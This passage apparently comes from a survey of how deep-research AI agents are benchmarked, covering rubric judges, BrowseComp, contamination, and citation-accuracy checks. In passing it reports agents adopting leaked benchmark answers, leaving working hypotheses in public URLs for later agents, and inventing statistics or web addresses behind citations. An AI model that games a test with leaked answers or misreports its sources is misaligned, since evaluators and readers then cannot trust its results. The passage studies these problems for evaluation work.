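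*ResearchRubrics* also tested having a model rewrite human criteria to make them fuller. The researchers measured agreement between the judge and people using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each type of verdict equally. On reports from Google's agent, agreement fell from 0.76 with the original criteria to 0.56 with the rewritten ones. The researchers think the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. This is a good reason not to let a model edit a finished rubric unsupervised. It is weaker evidence against criteria that a model writes from scratch, because they have no original meaning to change.

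### Should a criterion contain the answer?

In the bus example, the judge can penalise the outdated price only if it knows the current one. Li and colleagues think this is a general weakness of rubrics, including human ones. If a criterion merely requires the report to give reasons for the loss of workers in small cities, a judge can confirm that some reasons are there but may not know whether they are right. Their own criterion requires the report to attribute the loss to a mismatch in the kinds of jobs available, so a judge can check the report against it without knowing the subject.

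To get criteria of this kind, they started from 132 expert-written review articles with licences that allow reuse. A model turned each article into a task and a list of criteria, then checked the article against the criteria. If the article met fewer than 90% of the criteria for information or for analysis, the model started again. Annotators then removed redundant and illogical criteria, and experts spent more than 400 hours revising the rest. The result was 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task.

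That is roughly two and a half minutes of expert time per criterion. *ResearchRubrics* spent more than an hour per criterion, although its total includes writing the questions. Someone who reviews a finished list is also likely to correct its criteria but less likely to think of missing ones, which *ResearchRubrics* calls anchoring bias.

LiveResearchBench took 1,500 hours of human work to build. Wang and colleagues surveyed users about what they would ask a research agent, and experts drafted questions to match. Research agents from OpenAI and Google then asked clarifying questions about each draft, and the experts revised it until it specified details such as scope and audience. GPT-5 wrote the checklists, and several groups of experts reviewed them. A typical item is whether the report provides the market size for 2024 and 2025. An invented figure would satisfy that item, so the benchmark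 has separate measures for contradictions and for citations.

Scoring each measure separately showed that an agent could do well on one and poorly on another. Grok-4 Heavy had the best coverage, at 89.3, but one of the lowest scores for consistency, at 59.4. OpenAI's agent scored 85.0 for coverage but only 30.9 for attaching sources to its claims.

LiveResearchBench has a milder version of the circularity problem. GPT-5 drafted the checklists and was one of the two judges, and the three systems with the highest averages all ran on GPT-5. GPT-5 may simply have been the best model at the time. Two of the three systems ranked only 11th and 13th out of 17 on coverage, the measure that uses those checklists, so any advantage must have come from something other than the checklists.

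Criteria that contain the answer reintroduce an answer key, so an economist's good report on buses could fail many criteria drawn from an engineer's article. No agent that Li and colleagues tested met even half the criteria, and they conclude that agents are still far behind human experts. But the source articles were almost certain to score well, because the model had to write criteria that its article would pass. The fair comparison would be with a second expert who answered the same question without seeing the article, and that expert might also fail half the criteria.

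Agents can also find the source article online, so Li and colleagues tell them not to open it. The researchers also give no credit for a correct point if the report cites that article as its source. They can't enforce the instruction not to open it on commercial products, which run their own searches.

### A company's own benchmark

*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark from Perplexity, and Perplexity's agent leads it. In the original results, the agent scored 70.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 59.8%, Google's agent 59.0% and OpenAI's 52.1%. Claude ran with web search but without its research mode, which Anthropic didn't offer to developers as a separate service.

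The tasks come from real requests. Perplexity sampled 1,000 difficult ones from September and October 2025 and used a model to remove personal details and then make the requests more specific and demanding. For example, a request about executive pay at Google became a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. After further filtering, 100 tasks remained. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors and lawyers, wrote the rubrics with help from a model, and each task has about 39 criteria.

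DRACO's scoring formula resembles that of *ResearchRubrics*, but with yes-or-no verdicts and far harsher penalties. Positive weights go up to +20, while dangerous medical advice can lose a report 500 points. If a task's positive weights add up to 250, that penalty reduces an otherwise perfect report to zero, the lowest possible score. DRACO also reports a pass rate, which ignores the weights and counts each avoided mistake as a pass. Since about 11% of the criteria describe mistakes, a blank report would get a pass rate of about 11%.

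A company that writes its own test can bias it in its own favor without meaning to. Perplexity rewrote the requests to include more context and a clearer scope because it had found that such requests succeeded more often on its own product. If its agent handles these requests unusually well, the benchmark will overstate the agent's quality. Perplexity also chose the main AI judge, based on an internal study.

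Some of the design works against Perplexity, however. Perplexity sampled requests from conversations in which its users had shown dissatisfaction. Whenever its agent scored above 90% on a task, the specialists had to revise the task or its rubric, and they did so for about 45% of the tasks. Only the Perplexity agent's scores triggered revisions, so the revisions probably lowered its score more than its rivals'. The tasks and rubrics are public, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the evaluation.

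Perplexity's agent did less well on an outside benchmark. It came seventh when Li and colleagues tested eight agents available in November 2025. The agent that leads DRACO is a later version built on Claude Opus, so both results could be right. Still, a buyer should give more weight to a lead that also appears on a test from a group with no commercial interest in the result.

Perplexity isn't alone in this. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a page that tracks results on the benchmark, shows Anthropic's models in the top four places as of June 2026. Anthropic ran those evaluations itself, with one of its models as the judge. Meituan's report also includes an in-house benchmark, but its agent came second there, half a point behind ChatGPT.

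### Scores in late 2026

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) has the most useful recent comparison because it tests four research agents on three public benchmarks and names the judge for each. The agents included ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude with Opus 5 and Gemini with 3.7 Flash.

| Research agent | DeepResearch Bench (judge: GPT-5.5) | DeepResearch Bench II (judge: GPT-5.5) | *ResearchRubrics* (judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
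|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

LongCat's lead on DeepResearch Bench is tiny, and Meituan doesn't claim that any of these differences are statistically significant. Some agents also lack scores for some tasks, and Claude's result on ResearchRubrics comes from an outside source that Meituan couldn't check task by task.

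The highest score on the official DeepResearch Bench leaderboard on September 14 was 55.99, for an agent called ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch. This implies that its reports received marks about 27% higher than the reference reports did. If the reference reports average close to 8 out of 10, the leading agents are near the highest score the formula allows, and the benchmark will soon distinguish poorly between them.

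On DRACO, the highest score that Steel.dev lists is 86.4%, for Claude Mythos 5. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6.

Separate scores for each dimension show a weakness in readability that LongCat's totals hide. On DeepResearch Bench, it led on comprehensiveness, depth and instruction-following but scored below ChatGPT and Claude on readability. Meituan acknowledges that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive. On Meituan's in-house benchmark, LongCat scored 53 for presentation and ChatGPT scored 75. A reader with little time, such as a city councillor, might well prefer the agent with the lower total.

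### When the judge changes

Anyone can rerun the same test only if the judge model is still available. Google announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026, so Du and colleagues needed a replacement judge. They tested three models on 200 reports that people had already scored, and chose GPT-5.5 because it agreed best overall with the human scores. For a few weeks they accepted results from either judge but kept them on separate leaderboards. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) had the same problem with ScholarQA-CS2 and switched to newer models from the same families.

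Because Du and colleagues kept the original reports and marked them again, it is possible to see how much the scores moved:

| Benchmark | Agent | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.88 | 49.98 |
| DeepResearch Bench | OpenAI | 46.98 | 47.84 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Perplexity | 42.25 | 43.05 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Grok | 40.24 | 41.22 |
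| DeepResearch Bench II | OpenAI (o3) | 45.40 | 43.00 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.60 | 41.40 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.98 | 39.98 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Doubao | 40.99 | 37.36 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Perplexity | 38.58 | 33.65 |

Scores went up by about a point on DeepResearch Bench and down by two to five points on DeepResearch Bench II. Not all of this is due to the judge, since the new version of DeepResearch Bench also cleans up reports differently and the new results for DeepResearch Bench II ignore images. Whatever the cause, comparing an old score with a new one is misleading. On DeepResearch Bench II, LongCat's 51.35 is 6 points above the 45.40 originally published for OpenAI's agent, but its lead is more than 8 points when the same judge scores both. On DeepResearch Bench, LongCat's lead over the original winner shrinks from 6.4 points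 to 5.3 under the same judge, so no fixed correction would work for both benchmarks.

The differences on DRACO are much larger. Perplexity had three judges mark the same reports:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Google | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
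| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

A score of 60% on DRACO therefore means very little unless the judge is known. Only the top places in the ranking are stable across judges, although *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable. OpenAI's agent scores more than five points above Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini 3 Pro is the judge, but more than nine points below it when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be favouring another Claude model, but GPT-5.2 also scores Claude Opus 4.5 slightly higher than OpenAI's agent, so Gemini 3 Pro may be the unusual judge.

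In a more recent example reported by Steel.dev, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% when Anthropic ran the test with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and 58.8% when OpenRouter ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge. The two companies ran the model separately, so its reports may have differed in quality as well.

Rescoring old reports with the new judge fixes most of this, if someone has kept them. It won't work for every task in LiveResearchBench. Some questions ask for developments up to the present and insert the test date, so a 2025 report and a 2026 report answer different questions.

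## The case for short questions with checkable answers

Supporters of short questions point out that verdicts on reports vary widely with the judge. Experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues often disagreed about which report was better, and scores on DRACO depended heavily on which AI model was the judge. A question about the year a factory opened has one right answer, regardless of the grader's preferences. An AI model often grades these answers too, but it only has to decide whether a short reply matches the reference answer.

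The argument for short questions is that an agent must be able to find facts before it can write a sound report, even though a report is more than a set of short answers. An agent that can't find out what an electric bus costs can't write a sound report on whether to buy one, however good its prose. Li and colleagues' results fit this view, since OpenAI's agent met most of their criteria for presentation but fewer than half of those for finding the relevant information.

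### Working backwards from the answer

The best-known test of this kind is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), each question writer picked a person, place or thing, chose several properties that together identify it, and asked for the thing that has all of them.

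Suppose a writer starts with an answer, the invented city of Varnholm, and asks which city bought its first electric bus in the year its tram depot burned down, when its transport director was a former professional handball player. Someone who already has the name can confirm it from about three pages, but anyone else has to consider every city with electric buses, and no search engine lists cities by their officials' former jobs.

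The writers also confirmed that another person couldn't answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent failed.

A few of the questions may have other answers that fit as well as the official one. A writer can check that Varnholm fits every clue but can hardly check that no other city does.

### A test near its ceiling

In April 2025, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of the questions and OpenAI's research agent answered 51.5%. Allabadi and colleagues later gave 60 of the questions to an open-source agent and to systems from Anthropic and Google, and all three scored zero. By October 2026, Steel.dev listed 104 results, with these at the top:

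| System | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | Four agents in parallel |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | One agent |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | One model, which condenses its working text when it grows long |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | One agent with up to 10 million tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | One model |

These gaps are too small to mean much. For a score near 91% on 1,266 questions, the 95% margin of error is:

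1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1266) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

First and fifth place are 1.8 points apart. Comparing two systems question by question would be more precise than comparing their totals, because both answer the same questions, but it requires their individual answers. Published scores for the same model also vary. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.4%, while Steel.dev lists 88.0%. This 0.6-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between first and second place.

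The ranking also depends on which set-up is counted. Steel.dev ranks Claude Mythos 5 by its single-agent score of 88.0%, but notes that several Mythos agents working together reached 93.3%, which would put it first. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, varies the search provider and the number of search turns while keeping the model fixed. Its best result in August was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. Three of the top five scores fall inside that range.

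BrowseComp therefore no longer separates the leading systems, though it still separates weaker ones. Small and cheap agents score anywhere from 10% to 84%.

### Searching or remembering

A high score may also come partly from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by removing all search tools and giving models four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5 got at least one attempt right on 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on about 20%. Four attempts make a lucky guess more likely, but nobody was supposed to be able to answer these questions without long searches.

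The researchers then let models search a stored collection from which they had removed every document supporting the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2% with this search, down from 26.1% with no search. *LiveBrowseComp* takes the drop as a sign that agents guess first and use the web mainly to confirm the guess, since a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer. A reader of research reports might instead think that an agent that drops a claim after finding no support for it is doing what a careful author should do, although BrowseComp would mark it wrong.

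To test how well models search when they can't rely on memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions. Each depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a software flaw or a minor sports result. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. The same models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp, and each did 14 to 36 points worse on the new questions. The new questions don't seem to be inherently harder, because human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's.

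The same three models led both tests, so BrowseComp's ranking was at least somewhat informative. The order changed more among the lower-ranked models. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, probably because it had relied less on memory than its rivals.

### A live web or a stored one

Agents in real use search the live web, but the live web is poorly suited to measuring their performance. Allabadi and colleagues got a different ranking of pages each time they submitted the same query, so their agent repeats each query and keeps the pages that appear most often. Correct answers also change. If a benchmark lists $700,000 as the price of an electric bus, an agent that correctly finds today's price of $900,000 gets no credit. *LiveBrowseComp* excluded facts that were still changing, such as box-office totals and league standings.

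Benchmark answers can also leak onto pages that an agent finds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such leaks on six medical benchmarks. On one old, widely copied benchmark, the agent they studied most closely found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. After seeing a leaked answer, the agent usually switched to that answer within a turn or two.

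The leaks raised scores much less than their number would suggest. Wang and colleagues estimate that they inflated scores by up to 4%. Google's research agent opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks can have added very little. Merely reaching a site that hosts benchmark data didn't reliably help either. On questions where agents reached such a site, they did better in four of the benchmarks and worse in the other two.

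Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction in March to the model's BrowseComp results. A better method of detecting leaked or otherwise unintended solutions lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, the new method flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the pages involved and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The correction covers only what Anthropic's earlier check had missed, so a developer with no such check could have a larger problem. A quarter of a point matters a little when less than a point separates first place from second.

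Blocking known pages may not be enough, because testing creates new ones. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an example from Anthropic's investigation. Some commercial websites turn each search query into a permanent public page. When an agent searches such a site for part of a BrowseComp question, it leaves its working hypothesis in the new page's web address, where a later agent can find it.

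A stored collection avoids most of these problems. DeepResearchGym (2025) gives every agent the same frozen documents to search. FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench (2025), unrelated to the DeepResearch Bench of Du and colleagues, uses stored pages for its 89 tasks. Researchers can rerun these tests a year later and know that any change in the score came from the agent. They can also experiment by changing the collection, as *LiveBrowseComp* did when it removed the supporting documents.

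The drawback of a frozen web is that its pages go out of date. They still list the bus at $700,000 after the real price changes, which puts an agent that knows the current price from its training at a disadvantage. A frozen web also contains only the pages that someone saved, so an agent with an unusual but sensible search plan may find nothing.

### Questions made from documents

Writing questions by hand is slow, and training an agent takes a lot of them. Several teams, including the developers of the research agent QUEST, therefore use synthetic tasks. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, generate both the questions and a small web to search:

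1. The developers choose a document collection, such as company filings, and as few as 100 seeds, which can be company names or users' queries.
2. A research agent explores the collection from each seed. It then writes a question based on what it found, along with a verifier for marking answers.
3. The system simulates the searches that another agent would probably make when trying to answer, and downloads the resulting pages once.
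4. The agent in training practises on the stored pages and never touches the live web.

The second step uses the same method as BrowseComp. Because the question-writing agent already has the relevant documents, it can write questions that it might fail to answer if it had to find those documents itself. It can also misread a document, and then the verifier will reward the wrong answer.

Earlier researchers had found that agents trained on stored pages did worse on the real web. Chen and colleagues trained a small model both ways, in three subject areas, and tested all versions on the live web:

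| Training | Accuracy on the live web | Cost of search during training | Waiting for searches, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | | |
| Live search | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Simulated search | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

Simulated search scored 2.8 points higher than live search for about 1/260 of the cost. The difference may not mean that simulation is better, and Chen and colleagues claim only that they saw no loss. The same questions gave worse results with a fixed collection of pages such as Wikipedia. Surprisingly, a weaker search engine produced a better agent than a stronger engine did, apparently because the agent learned to keep looking.

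The finished model has only 4 billion parameters. It averaged 49.3% over ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open research agent, and it scored 44.6% on BrowseComp. This is good evidence that stored pages work for training. The experiment didn't address whether a test on stored pages ranks finished agents in the same order as a live test.

### What a short answer leaves out

The main objection is that short questions test an agent's ability to find information but not to synthesize it. An agent can identify Varnholm without weighing conflicting evidence or deciding what a reader needs to know. Only about a fifth of the questions on Search Arena were factual lookups, and few of those would have resembled a BrowseComp puzzle.

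Defenders can reply that finding information is necessary for a good report, even if it isn't sufficient. If so, a very low score should rule out a good report, but a high score would be only weak evidence of one. There is little direct evidence on whether short-answer scores predict report quality. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are 0.4 points apart on BrowseComp, and the research agents built on them were also close in Meituan's comparison of reports, where ChatGPT led Claude on two benchmarks and trailed it on the third. But two nearly equal systems can't show much about whether short-answer scores predict report quality in general. A useful study would run a dozen agents of very different strength, each in one fixed set-up, and compare their short-answer scores with experts' ratings of their reports.

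### Scoring a table of derived quantities

*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that fall between a short question and a report. Each of its 100 tasks is a table with eight rows for comparable things, usually companies, and eight columns for questions about them. Only one column requires a number that a source states directly. Four require numbers that the agent must calculate from several sources, two require projections or what-if estimates, and one tests whether the agent can handle conflicting or missing evidence.

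One cell asks for the gross profit per vehicle at BYD, a Chinese carmaker. The agent needs the revenue of the car business (602 billion yuan), its gross margin (20.2%) and the number of vehicles delivered (4.27 million):

602 billion × 0.202 / 4.27 million ≈ 28,500 yuan per vehicle

GPT-5.5 found all three numbers but multiplied the margin by the whole company's revenue, 777 billion yuan. That gives about 36,800 yuan, which is 29% too high (Xie and colleagues say it is 34% too low, but their own figures contradict this). A BrowseComp-style test would only mark the answer wrong. DeepWeb-Bench gave it half credit, and it requires agents to show their derivation, so a developer can see which step failed.

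Each cell earns 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. If no authoritative source discloses a number, the agent earns full credit for explaining that it isn't available, half credit for a wide range with a method, and no credit for a precise figure. This penalises agents for inventing numbers, which BrowseComp can't do because all its questions have answers. GPT-5.5 graded the cells and also came first, so there is again a mild circularity problem, although its marks agreed well with human marks on a sample of 200 cells (a kappa of 0.82).

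Nine models scored between 16.8% and 33.4%, so this test still has plenty of room at the top. Five of them also have BrowseComp results on Steel.dev:

| Model | BrowseComp | DeepWeb-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.4% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 79.3% | 28.2% |

Kimi scored highest of the five models on BrowseComp and lowest on DeepWeb-Bench. The set-ups were very different, so this is weaker evidence against short questions than it looks. Kimi's 86.3% on BrowseComp came from a swarm of cooperating agents, and with one agent and plain tools it scored 62.4% in the *LiveBrowseComp* tests. On DeepWeb-Bench, each model had 30 minutes to fill 64 cells, less than half a minute each, and any cell left empty scored zero.

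Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck. Two annotators examined 500 failed cells and attributed only 12% to 14% of them to a failure to find an available source. The stronger models most often made calculation errors, while the weaker ones most often gave a precise number that no source supported. If Xie and colleagues are right, testing only whether models can find information misses most of their failures. But the models averaged only 32.8% on the column that asks for directly stated numbers, compared with 26.1% on calculated numbers. If finding and reading sources were nearly solved, they should have scored much higher on the stated numbers.

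The conclusion also seems to clash with the results of Li and colleagues, whose agents did worst at finding relevant information, but the two benchmarks involve different tasks. DeepWeb-Bench questions specify which companies and quantities to look up. An agent writing a report on electric buses has to realise for itself that the cost of retraining mechanics matters, and a question with a fixed answer can test that only if the person who wrote the question has already thought of it.

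## Checking whether citations support the claims

Rubrics and short questions work only if someone has chosen the right things to ask about. Checking claims avoids this problem because the evaluator starts from what the agent wrote. Supporters of this approach think evaluators should check whether a reader can trust a report before considering how thorough or well written it is. Citation support is easier to check automatically than factual correctness because the report links to the pages that each claim should be compared with.

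Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that agents now write reports so easily that checking them has become the bottleneck. A careful reader has to work out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts. The authors therefore want every key claim to link to specific evidence. They also want evaluators to measure how much effort an audit takes and whether a report discloses contradictions, which most citation checks leave out.

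Results from *DEER* show why a separate check is useful. GPT-5.2 wrote reports with and without web search. Those without search had almost no evidence behind them but scored slightly higher on all five measures of report quality, including structure and analytical soundness. On information integrity, which depends on checking claims against sources, they scored 2.1, compared with 5.6 for the reports with search.

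### From report to score

Most citation checkers work in roughly the same way:

1. An AI model or a simple program splits the report into separate claims.
2. It pairs each claim with the web addresses that the report cites for it.
3. A program fetches the text of each page.
4. An AI judge decides whether the text supports the claim.
5. The program combines the verdicts into one or two percentages.

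The two standard percentages are citation recall and citation precision:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose the report on electric buses makes 20 claims that need a citation, and its sources fully support 12 of them. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%. Some claims have several citations, so the report has 30 in total, and 21 of those support their claims. Its precision is 21/30, or 70%. Recall measures how much of the report a reader could confirm by following the links, and precision measures how often a link supports its claim. Unlike AutoSurvey's version of recall, this one counts uncited claims as failures.

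An agent could raise either number without doing more research. If it deleted the nine bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. If it deleted the eight claims without full support, recall would rise to 100%. Both changes would make the report easier to trust, but deleting the claims might remove the report's only mention of charging costs.

### What FACT rewards

FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, measures citation accuracy and effective citations, but not recall. Du and colleagues have an AI model pair each cited statement with the URL cited for it. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one. It then judges whether the page supports the statement in each remaining pair. *Citation accuracy* is the share of pairs that pass, averaged over tasks. *Effective citations* is the average number of passing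 pairs per report.

The first results, from spring 2025, show how far apart the two numbers can be. The last column is a rough estimate from the other two:

| Research agent | Citation accuracy | Effective citations | Unsupported citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 | about 3 |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 | about 2 |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 | about 25 |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 | about 12 |

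Citation accuracy is a form of precision, so an agent can score very well by citing sources for a few safe claims and leaving the rest uncited, although a report with no citations scores zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest accuracy of any system, 94.0%, with fewer than ten effective citations per report.

The count of effective citations favors reports with many citations, because each supported citation raises it and unsupported ones don't lower it. Gemini's agent easily had the highest count, although its reports contained about 25 unsupported citations each. FACT removes repeated facts only when they cite the same page, so an agent that cites ten pages for one fact can get credit ten times.

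These numbers are still in use. Yu and colleagues adopted both in 2026 as part of their definition of success for research reports.

### Claims without a citation of their own

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) checks cited and uncited statements separately. For a cited statement, an AI model finds the most relevant passage on the cited page and compares it with the statement. For an uncited statement, two Gemini models with web access each give three verdicts on whether it is correct, and the majority decides.

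In reports from July 2025, the cited pages supported 78.9% of the cited statements by OpenAI's agent, while the voters accepted 95.8% of its uncited ones. For Google's agent, the figures were 72.9% and 92.2%. A cited statement has to match one particular page, while an uncited statement passes if the voters find backing for it anywhere, so the gap doesn't mean that agents are more reliable when they cite nothing. The voters are also closely related models, so they may make the same mistakes.

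The *ReportBench* counts also allow a rough estimate of recall. OpenAI's reports averaged 88 cited and 39 uncited statements, and a reader could have confirmed about 70 of those 127 (55%) by following the links. For Google's agent, the estimate is about 70 of 146 (48%).

That estimate may be too harsh, because a writer doesn't normally repeat a citation after every sentence. *DEER* therefore has an AI model trace each sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on, and adds their citations to its own:

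sources to check for a sentence = its own citations + the citations of every earlier sentence it depends on

*DEER* gives the example of a report that cites a page for the claim that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45% efficiency in the laboratory. The next sentence attributes the efficiency to layers of different materials, and a sentence in the following paragraph predicts that solar farms will need less land. Neither has a citation, but both build on the first sentence, so the judge checks them against the same page. The report also claims that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, but the judge never checks this because it doesn't build on anything with a source.

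A reader should probably worry most about the hurricane claim. A high pass rate among the checkable claims gives little information about it, so evaluators also need to know how many claims had no source at all. Tracing also relies on an AI model to find and classify the claims in a report. Compared with expert labels, the model in the low-cost version that *DEER* uses found 91% of the claims and separated checkable from uncheckable ones with an F1 score of 0.79. Some claims therefore never reach the judge, while others are sent to it by mistake.

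### Rates measured in 2026

The *DeepTRACE* audit by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, a range people often quote. They built two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Comparing the two shows when a report lists the right source but cites the wrong one. The audit covered 2025 products, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

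Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 newer models as research agents on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. These are six of their results:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
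| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked a few links and checked only whether the pages looked relevant would be far too confident that the citations support the claims. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

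The method probably makes the last column look somewhat worse than it should. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, including sentences the citation may not be meant to cover. A claim also fails if the judge is uncertain.

Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse when agents searched more. When they raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all links still worked. They attribute the drop to information overload. Another possible explanation is that an agent with two tool calls can only write about what it found in them, so its report may contain fewer and simpler claims. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same claims at different search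 depths.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured recall for the three leading open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench as of May 2026. On 20 tasks, recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In a larger test on 50 tasks, AI-Q had a precision of 87.6%, meaning most of its citations were good. But its recall was 64.5%, so more than a third of the claims that needed support didn't fully have it, which a benchmark that reported only precision would not have shown.

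TrajectoryKit's errors were also more serious. It often invented a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. Its RACE score was still competitive with MS-Agent's, so the rubric-based score did little to reveal the problem.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced each error to the part of the system that introduced it. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports came from the lead agent, which writes the report from other agents' notes. About 70% of the lead agent's errors were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source, and the rest were claims that its notes didn't support. When the researchers told the lead agent not to use information without citations, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, with no change in the RACE score. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the exact size of the recall gain is uncertain. Still,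 the instruction is easy to try, and the researchers wouldn't have thought of it from preference votes alone.

### Pages the checker can't read

A checker that can't open a page has to count the claim as a failure, exclude it or put it in a separate category. *DeepTRACE* excluded the sources behind about 15% of URLs, which led to a paywall, a missing page or another error, on the grounds that users probably couldn't have read them either. That seems fair for a missing page, but a hospital librarian or a bank analyst may well have a subscription to a paywalled source.

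The choice can change an agent's apparent quality completely. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a study from JPMorganChase, had four commercial agents write investment reports in the formats of two research firms. With the second firm's format, the results were:

| Agent | Supported | Unsupported | Unverifiable | Supported, if unverifiable claims are left out |
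|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 88% |
| Perplexity | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% | 82% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% | 79% |
| Grok | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% | 47% |

Gemini's agent looks almost as bad as Grok's if unverifiable claims count as failures, but almost as good as Perplexity's if they don't. Its unverifiable citations included inaccessible links and generic or constantly changing pages, such as a live price page that no longer shows the figure an agent took from it. Leaving 43% of claims without a usable source is a serious defect for readers, but it is a different defect from misreading sources, so a separate category for unverifiable claims is useful to developers.

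A dead link may point to a page that has since disappeared, or the agent may have made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separated the two by looking for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. In the 2025 reports from DeepResearch Bench, 18.5% of the addresses cited by Google's agent didn't work, including 13.3% that had no archived copy and had probably never existed. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% didn't work, but only 3.5% appeared to be invented.

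Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, but some could be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would look invented. They did avoid the common mistake of counting as dead any page that blocks automated visitors. When they opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live.

Invented web addresses are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls, blocking and timeouts. It also doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim.

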